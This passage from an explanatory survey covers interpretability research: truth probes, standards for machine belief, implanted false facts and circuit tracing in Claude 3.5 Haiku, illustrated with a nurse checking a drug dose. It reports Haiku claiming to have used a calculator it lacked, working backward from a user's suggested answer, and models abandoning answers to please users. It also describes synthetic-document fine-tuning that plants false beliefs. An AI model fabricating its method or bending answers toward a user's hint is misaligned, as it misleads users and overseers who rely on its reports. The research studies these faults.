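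To see whether this is enough, they trained a transformer with a single layer on sequences of four items: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example France, Paris, Churchill, British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the facts can use the first pair to work out which kind of sequence it is in. If there are many possible attributes, this saves it on average

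$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the last item. The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are, but even at 99 percent a truth direction appeared.

Within about 1,000 batches of training, the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct last attribute even when the first pair was false. A linear classifier could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised fact when the first pair was false.

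Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the model. The layer adds the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the attribute in the text. When the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. The transformer then rescales every vector to a standard length. This magnifies what remains in the shorter ones, including the prediction for the second subject, so the model is more confident after a true pair. The rescaling also lets a linear probe read whether the statement is true. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without it, no linear boundary separates true from false at the first attribute in this model.

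Large models are far more complicated, and the researchers think this is probably only one of several routes to a truth direction. Still, Llama 3 8B behaved as they expected. In one comparison, after false sentences, it assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability than after true ones. Adding a multiple of $\mu_T-\mu_F$ to its activations tended to raise that probability. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's predictions and isn't merely detectable by a probe.

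The one-layer model treats a statement as true if it gives the attribute that appears most often with the subject in training. If large models work similarly, a wrong maximum dose that hundreds of websites had copied from each other would match what the model memorised and be classified as true. For a medicine that hardly appears in the training text, the model would have no memorised dose to compare with 40 mg.

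### When activations reveal more than answers

Using a probe is worth the extra work only if it reveals something that the model's answer doesn't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The conclusion followed in half of the 1,200 trials, and in the other half a single edit had made it wrong. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Yet a logistic regression probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

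Part of this result came from the text itself. Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises alone scored 0.759. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many of the edited conclusions sounded implausible. The cleanest test used edits that swapped who did what without changing the words. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model had computed something about whether the conclusion followed.

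Villuri and colleagues looked at the last step before the answer to find where this information got lost. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and this one answered YES whenever the YES logit was higher than the NO logit. The margin between the two was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). But it was positive in every trial, so the model always answered YES, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off of zero. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81 percent on structures they had not used to choose it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81 percent.

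Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different cut-off or better prompting |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing, since a linear probe finds no verdict to recover |

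On this account, a probe is necessary only when a model is concealing something. The small model's problem was mostly miscalibration. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added little. When the researchers had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

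Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a larger gap on factual questions. They measure knowledge of a fact by the share of pairs, each with one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, in which a score $S$ ranks the correct one higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the bracketed term is 1 if the ranking is right and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities. The experiments covered three models and about 1,700 questions, with up to 1,000 different sampled answers to each question. A linear probe beat the best of three output scores by 40 percent on average, with gains of 57 percent for Gemma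 2 9B and only 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. When asked whether candidate answers were true, it rated "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" equally. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, even though Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although no sampled answer was correct.

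A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap between the probe and the output scores, because $K$ depends only on the order of answers to the same question, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. Training might explain some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, while the output scores had no such training. A trained correction of the output scores might have narrowed the gap.

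Asking the model can also work well. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models whose training makes them censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The models often answer falsely but sometimes give the true facts, so they evidently have the information. On 90 such questions, the researchers showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The verdicts were nearly as good as those of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model that served as the upper bound. Probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as this questioning on the smaller Qwen model and worse on the larger one, but took less compute to run.

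However, the results depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. Self-assessments are also outputs, so a developer could train a model to give false ones, although the censorship training had left these judgements largely intact. There is less reason to expect such training for ordinary medical questions. On those, Mishra and colleagues' probes did no better on their two larger models than the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct.

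### What a score of 0.9 says about the dose

Suppose an examiner runs a probe like Mishra and colleagues' on the nurse's answer, and it returns 0.9 for 40 mg. The activations then lie on the side of the boundary where correct exam answers lay in training, but that doesn't make the answer 90 percent likely to be right. The probes' raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.34, which a standard correction reduced only to 0.135. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the correct answer "Volvo" a score of 0.08, which was still higher than its score for any wrong answer.

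A score like this could still help the nurse decide when to look up the label. At a cut-off of 0.5, the medical probes classified about 70 percent of exam answers correctly. If a model got 90 out of 100 doses right, and the probe was correct 70 percent of the time for both right and wrong doses, the probe would flag 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 27 of the right ones. Of the 66 answers it passed, 3 would be wrong, an error rate of about 4.5 percent instead of 10 percent. This assumes that the probe works as well on the model's own mistakes as on wrong options written by examiners, which nobody has shown. Mishra and colleagues do not consider probes at this level good enough for safety monitoring with patients.

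A different kind of probe is better suited to detecting whether the model guessed. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 32 times and trained a probe to predict, from the activations on the question, how often the model would answer correctly. Interventions inside the network that changed a model's accuracy mostly changed the probe's output too, which suggests that a model's uncertainty arises in the same places as its answers. The nurse could infer from a low score that the model probably doesn't know this medicine, though such probes tend to do worse on kinds of questions they weren't trained on.

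Neither kind of probe identifies where the 40 mg figure came from. The truth score could be 0.9 whether the model recalled it, copied it, calculated it or agreed with the nurse. The examiner can remove the nurse's hint and run the probe again. If the score for 40 mg drops sharply, it depended on the hint. If it stays at 0.9, it didn't, but the leaflet might still be the wrong one.

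## Whether an internal truth signal amounts to a belief

A truth probe's score of 0.9 for the answer "40 mg" doesn't settle whether the model believes that 40 mg is the maximum dose. Some researchers doubt that a language model could believe anything, because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and people still track the truth about many things. A language model may likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

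An experimenter can find out what a person believes by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a model, which has no use for money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They propose four standards for judging whether an internal signal plays the role of belief, and a signal can meet each one to a different degree.

| Standard | What it requires | A test in the dose case |
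|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Read the signal for the doses of very common medicines and compare it with their labels |
| Coherence | The signal respects logic, and rewording a claim doesn't change it | Check that it accepts "the maximum is 40 mg", rejects "the maximum is not 40 mg", and handles both inside longer sentences |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the signal works across subjects | Train a probe on geography and test it on doses |
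| Use | The model relies on the signal when it decides what to output | Push the signal for "the maximum is 40 mg" towards false and see whether the model stops flagging a 50 mg prescription |

None of these is enough alone. To test accuracy, researchers need claims that everyone agrees on, and among such claims, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

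Testers can check whether an internal signal is coherent without knowing the correct answers, but a coherent signal doesn't necessarily track truth. A person's opinions can also be coherent, and the unsupervised probes of Farquhar and colleagues came to track the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompts.

### Changing the words

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well the separation between true and false statements survives superficial changes. They ran statements from four datasets through ten open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the words in the style of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated the statements into French and Spanish.

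The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements. If a probe trained on the original wording fails on new wording, it may have learned the wrong boundary. If a new probe fails too, the activations themselves probably separate true statements from false ones less well, at least in a form this kind of probe can read.

To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ it is

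$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

A model that gave each token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. The researchers fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that the separation disappears faster as the wording becomes less familiar.

On simple statements in their original wording, all three methods gave an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The decline was steeper when the model was asked whether the statement was true (a slope of −0.64) than with a small neural network (−0.46) or a linear probe (−0.43). With the neural network, the slope was −1.76 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, −0.77 on the science questions of OpenBookQA, and −0.47 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Slopes are comparable only within the same analysis, since another comparison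 in the paper gives −0.53 for MMLU.

Probes did not hold up better in larger models. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had one of the steepest declines (−1.53), while Gemma 3 4B barely declined (−0.07). AUROC also fell about as fast on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, although it started higher.

Some of this decline may be reasonable. A typo can turn one medicine's name into another's, and a model should then become less sure. The decline after translation is harder to justify, although machine translation makes mistakes. Translation lowered AUROC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. A nurse who asks in Spanish might get the same answer of 40 mg even though the model's truth signal is much weaker.

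Negation did not worsen the retrained neural network's performance. This suggests that the failure on "Penguins cannot fly" came from Azaria and Mitchell's probes, and that the models did distinguish true negations from false ones.

### Changing the subject

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* adds that whether a probe works on a statement depends on the kind of thinking the statement requires, as well as its topic. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts, but only in late enough layers. In early layers, the strongest direction separated true from false in opposite ways for plain and negated statements. By the middle layers, the strongest direction separated them in the same way for both.

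The probes did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Training on an easier version didn't solve this. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but along a different direction. Similarly, even probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A drug dose calculation can require several operations, such as multiplying 0.5 mg per kilogram by 80 kilograms, adjusting the result for kidney function and dividing it into three daily doses.

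When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", the truth direction for simple facts was also nearly at right angles to the direction without the question. So an examiner who trains a probe on bare statements can't assume that the probe will work when a nurse asks the model to check a statement.

A probe's accuracy on a new kind of statement has to be compared with what wording alone could achieve, so the text-only floor that Garg computes matters here too. The floor is the accuracy of a text classifier trained and tested on the same statements as the probe. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97 percent, against a floor of 49, when trained on number comparisons and tested on translations. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, they scored 96 and 99 percent for the two sizes of Llama 2, against a floor of 50.

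But when the same kind of probe was trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, its accuracy was 7 percent for the 13-billion-weight model and 55 percent for the 70-billion one. A classifier that had learned to accept "larger than" statements if they begin with a big number would score zero, because it would accept exactly the wrong "smaller than" statements. The smaller model's probe did nearly the same. At 7 percent, it still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. Herrmann and Levinstein would not count that as uniform, because on a new subject the examiner wouldn't know whether to reverse the labels.

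*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. This could explain both the successes and the failures. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) mostly worked on the other four.

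The same general truth probes barely beat guessing on a test that closely resembles the nurse's hint. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. The probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model abandoned its original answer to agree from cases where it kept to its own view. A probe trained on such cases had an AUROC above 0.95, so the model's activations did differ between the two.

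A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. This is evidence for a general truth direction, but weaker evidence than transfer to an unseen subject, because the training data included each kind of example. An examiner wants a general direction in order to read beliefs in areas where nobody knows the answers and so nobody can label training examples.

### Changing the context

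Adding a document to the prompt, such as a leaflet, can also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told models to support or refute a statement, with or without a document about it. For each statement, they subtracted the activations before a false response from those before a true one, then measured the angle between the difference vectors obtained with and without the document. These vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never identical. They differed more when the document contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. A probe trained without documents may therefore be least reliable when a document contradicts the model's memory, which is when an examiner would most like to know whether the model accepts the document or its memory.

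*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation can reverse the signal. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers, and the false answers soon moved to the "factual" side of the probe's boundary. The probe may have detected which answer was expected, so the researchers trained a new one on examples with and without the instruction, which forced it to find a direction that the instruction didn't reverse.

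They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. The new probe's classifications stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but reversed for questions on the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Because the correct answer about consciousness is open to dispute, the researchers also tested a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, where the answers were clearer, and found the same reversal. Gemma had written neither conversation. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the model adopts a role implied by the conversation.

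### Whether the model uses the signal

To test whether a model uses the signal, researchers change it and look at what the model does next. In the two-number example from the last section, the dose statement was at (4, 4), the truth direction was (3, −1) and the score was 3. Subtracting the truth direction moves the statement to (1, 5), where its score is −7, on the false side. The researcher then lets the model continue from there. Marks and Tegmark did this with real activations while asking models to judge statements as true or false, and measured how the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" changed.

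If the model switches from "true" to "false", the direction affects its verdict, but a belief should affect much more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Suppose a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the representation to give advice. If the only change is that it answers "false" when asked whether umbrellas help keep people dry, the representation might be a signal for which word to say.

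Most interventions so far are of the narrower kind. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along their truth vectors reliably flipped outputs. But they instructed the model in the prompt which side to take, so the vectors may partly encode that instruction. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a single direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

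Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best meets the standard of uniformity may therefore be one that the model doesn't use to answer, while the directions it does use differ between subjects. Someone could defend either as the better candidate for belief, but an examiner who wants to read the model's beliefs on a new subject needs a signal that is uniform across subjects and that the model uses to answer.

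### Facts that researchers implant

The tests so far examine what a model has already learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models false information and measured how deeply they adopted it. One of the 24 false facts was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another model writes tens of thousands of varied documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treat the false fact as true. The researchers then train the target model further on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

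They measured depth in three ways:

- Generality: the model should apply the fact where nobody mentions it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance.
- Robustness: it should keep to the fact when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- Internal representation: a probe should treat the implanted claim as it treats true ones.

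Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B did well on all three for most of the facts. They used the wrong temperature in their work and defended it in debate. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Facts that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

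The researchers also tried asserting the false facts in the prompt. The model then applied them in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. For most kinds of fact, ordinary truth probes classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the false claim came from the prompt or from fine-tuning. A claim can therefore get a high truth score even if the model would abandon it when challenged.

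Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, using the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. These probes had a good chance of finding any single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from the truths. They caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before. A probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claim, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have relied on those.

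Suppose someone implants the claim that the nurse's medicine has a maximum of 60 mg, when the label gives 40 mg. The model answers 60 mg, lets a 50 mg prescription pass, and defends the figure in an argument, and a probe classifies the claim as true. By Slocum and colleagues' tests, the model believes the claim. But the belief comes from invented documents, with nothing connecting the figure to the medicine, and the model would now believe 80 mg if the documents had used that figure.

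The nurse needs a reliable figure, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous when the model isn't to blame for it. One could argue that the model did nothing wrong, since thousands of apparently independent documents agreed and it had no way of seeing that they were forged. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the model's evidence, but decided against it, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Their accuracy standard applies to the signal as a whole, so a signal can meet it and still include a false belief about one medicine.

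The problem remains even if the implanted claim is true. If a model learned the correct maximum of 40 mg only from invented documents, it would hold that claim firmly, but it would be right only because the forger happened to pick the right number.

### No stable beliefs, or poor probes?

One reading of this evidence is that models have no stable beliefs for a probe to find, since the separation between true and false statements weakens when the question is asked in another language and can reverse after a few turns of conversation. The other reading is that models do have stable beliefs, but current probes miss them because researchers train the probes on a narrow set of statements or apply them to the wrong layer.

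Retraining a probe helps to decide between the two readings. If the new probe recovers the distinction, the old probe was at fault, which favours the second reading. This happened with negated statements, lists of five cities, and answers that a model had changed to please a user. With typos and translation, retrained probes still did badly. That supports the first reading but doesn't prove it, because the information could be at another position in the text or in a form that the probe can't read.

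The reversals in conversation are harder to classify. A reversed signal still separates one answer from the other, so the model still represents the difference. It may have changed its mind, or it may be representing what is true for the character it is playing, as an actor can without believing it. Humans change their minds too, but usually not because they were given a script. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's representations must be over a conversation to count as beliefs.

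The implanted facts are the best evidence that what a model holds to be true can be stable, since the plausible ones survived debate, long reasoning and direct instructions to doubt them. But the models learned these facts from thousands of documents that all agreed, so they don't show that a model is equally stable about an obscure medicine that appears twice in its training data.

Researchers could settle much of this question if they had a model whose beliefs they already knew, because they could test probes against it. They could try to make one by implanting facts, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they would then have to check whether the implanting worked, using essentially the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes. An implanted fact may also be part of a role, or disappear in a different context.

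## Tracing the computation that produces an answer

To learn where a model's beliefs came from, an examiner has to follow the computation from the prompt to the answer, because even a probe that read those beliefs perfectly would show only what they are.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing the computation that produces an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal patterns that influenced each other and the answer on one prompt. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

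### Building an attribution graph

An MLP consists of thousands of small units called neurons, each of which has one activation at each token. Neurons would be the obvious parts to put in the diagram, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, called features. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

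$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and the $W$s are weights that the transcoder learns. Training penalises inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".

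On a smaller test model, a version with features in place of the MLPs chose the same next token as the original only 50 percent of the time on prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. To correct for such errors when they draw the graph for a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms for the difference between the features' output and the MLPs' output, and they fix the attention patterns at the values the model used on that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.

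Once attention is fixed, the contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is its activation times a weight,

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

and the contributions to a target add up to its total input. Here is an invented example for the score of the token "40":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet gives 40 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| The nurse suggests 40 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
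| Typical tablet doses | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| This medicine's name | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error term | | | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

The leaflet contributed most to the answer and the nurse's hint contributed a little, while the medicine's name slightly favoured other answers. Nobody knows what the error term represents.

A real graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes that have little influence on the answer. To measure influence, they calculate what share of each node's input comes from each other node, ignoring signs. The leaflet feature supplies 3.0 of 5.8, or 52 percent, of the input to "40". If the figure in the leaflet's text supplies 90 percent of the input to that feature, the path from the text to the answer has a strength of 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47. If the matrix $S$ contains all these shares, the sum $S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots$ gives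 the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length. Pruning typically shrinks the graph tenfold, while the share of behaviour it explains falls by only 20 percent. The researchers then group related features by hand, for example several that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

### Testing the graph by intervention

A graph describes the corrected imitation, which may not work in the same way as the model. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the model itself. Based on the table above, switching off the leaflet feature should lower the score for "40" from 5.0 to 2.0. If the score drops only to 4.5, the graph either gives the leaflet too large a role or leaves out something that makes up for its loss.

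Activation patching can test the same idea without any features. Suppose the model's score for "40" is 4 points higher than its score for "30" when the leaflet gives 40, and 4 points lower when the leaflet gives 30. Overwriting states in the first run with their values from the second, one at a time, might give these results:

| State overwritten | "40" minus "30" | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|
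| None | 4 | 0% |
| Leaflet's figure, layer 10 | −2 | 75% |
| Leaflet's figure, layer 25 | 3.6 | 5% |
| End of the prompt, layer 10 | 3.8 | 2.5% |
| End of the prompt, layer 25 | −3 | 87.5% |

The share in the second row is $(4-(-2))/(4-(-4)) = 0.75$. At layer 10, the information that decides the answer is still mostly at the leaflet's figure, and by layer 25 it has moved to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. The nurse's hint is the same in both runs, so this comparison can't detect its influence. To detect it, the researcher needs a pair of prompts that differ only in the hint.

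Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew considerably over later layers.

### Recall in two steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

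When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This rules out a memorised sentence as the only basis of the answer, because if the model had only recalled a sentence, replacing Texas with California would not have produced California's capital. But a memorised association may have helped, since the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used the two steps and this shortcut in parallel.

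A model might answer a question about a brand-name medicine in the same way, first recalling the active ingredient and then that ingredient's maximum dose. An examiner who traced both steps would know which two facts to look up. The trace wouldn't show that those facts are correct, since a model that placed Dallas in Oklahoma could go through the same steps and answer "Oklahoma City".

In a medical case, the researchers also described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which is a sign of gallbladder disease. The first answer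 therefore depended on a diagnosis the model had not written down.

Another case was less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. But the graph showed only weak links from his symptoms to the heart condition that chest pain would indicate, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

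### A familiar name without an answer

Haiku declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it has no information about anyone of that name. Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features produces this response. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so the model answers the same question about Michael Jordan. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

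The same mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

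The trace therefore shows that the model answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, not because it had recalled a paper by him, and it then had to produce a plausible title. A nurse could run into the same problem when asking about a well-known medicine whose maximum dose for children hardly appears in the training text. If the model gave a figure, that would show only that it had recognised the medicine.

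This account of the mechanism is incomplete. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal activations to get an effect, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### A calculation bent towards the user's answer

Some answers come from a calculation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features compute an approximate sum of around 92 while others compute the last digit, 5, and together they produce 95. The model's own description of its method is different. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, both given with high confidence, so the answer depended on the digits in the question and not only on a memorised total.

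The case closest to the nurse's hint involves a harder calculation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku problems that included the cosine of 23,423 (about 0.755, with the angle in radians), which it can't calculate directly. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had got this value by dividing the user's 4 by 5, because its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5.

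Interventions supported this. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from answering 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new answer. By contrast, in a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, and the model gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

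In the version with the suggestion, the model's written working implies that it calculated the cosine first and got 4 from it, but the evidence rules this out. The evidence is weaker in the version with the imaginary calculator. Lindsey and colleagues found no calculation in the graph, but they point out that their method may have missed one. For example, the model could have used the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

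The same imbalance affects any attempt to use a graph to establish the basis of a claim. Interventions can show convincingly that the nurse's hint influenced the answer of 40 mg. If the hint is missing from the graph, it may still have influenced the answer through a route the graph omits, so the examiner should also try changing the hint to 400.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those they think they found only a small part of the mechanism. An examiner who picked a nurse's question at random would probably not be able to tell clearly what the model's answer was based on.

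One reason is the error terms. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues' smaller model, 80 percent of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or the prompt, and the rest came from errors. Because gaps accumulate along a path, they could trace only 61 percent of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. When they gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

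The method also fixes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information attention moved but not why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku three options for the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is what someone checking the basis of the answer would want to know.

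This matters for the look-alike label, which belongs to a product with a nearly identical name. A graph could show that the 40 came from that label but miss whether the model compared the product names before copying the figure, because that comparison probably depends on attention. Making the comparison is what separates a reliable process from a lucky one. Some researchers are trying to fill this gap. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces both attention and the MLPs with features, but in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than Haiku.

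Graphs also show only active features. In the Karpathy case, an important part of the explanation was that the "can't answer" features were suppressed, and the researchers found these features only by comparing questions about known and unknown names. An examiner who doesn't already suspect such a mechanism might not think to make that comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method in safety audits. If it finds no problem in a model, they would take that as only modest evidence that the model is safe. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to decompose models fully, has since given more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

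### Several explanations for one network

Even if a graph passes every test the researchers give it, another explanation might pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such rival explanations in networks small enough to search nearly all the possibilities.

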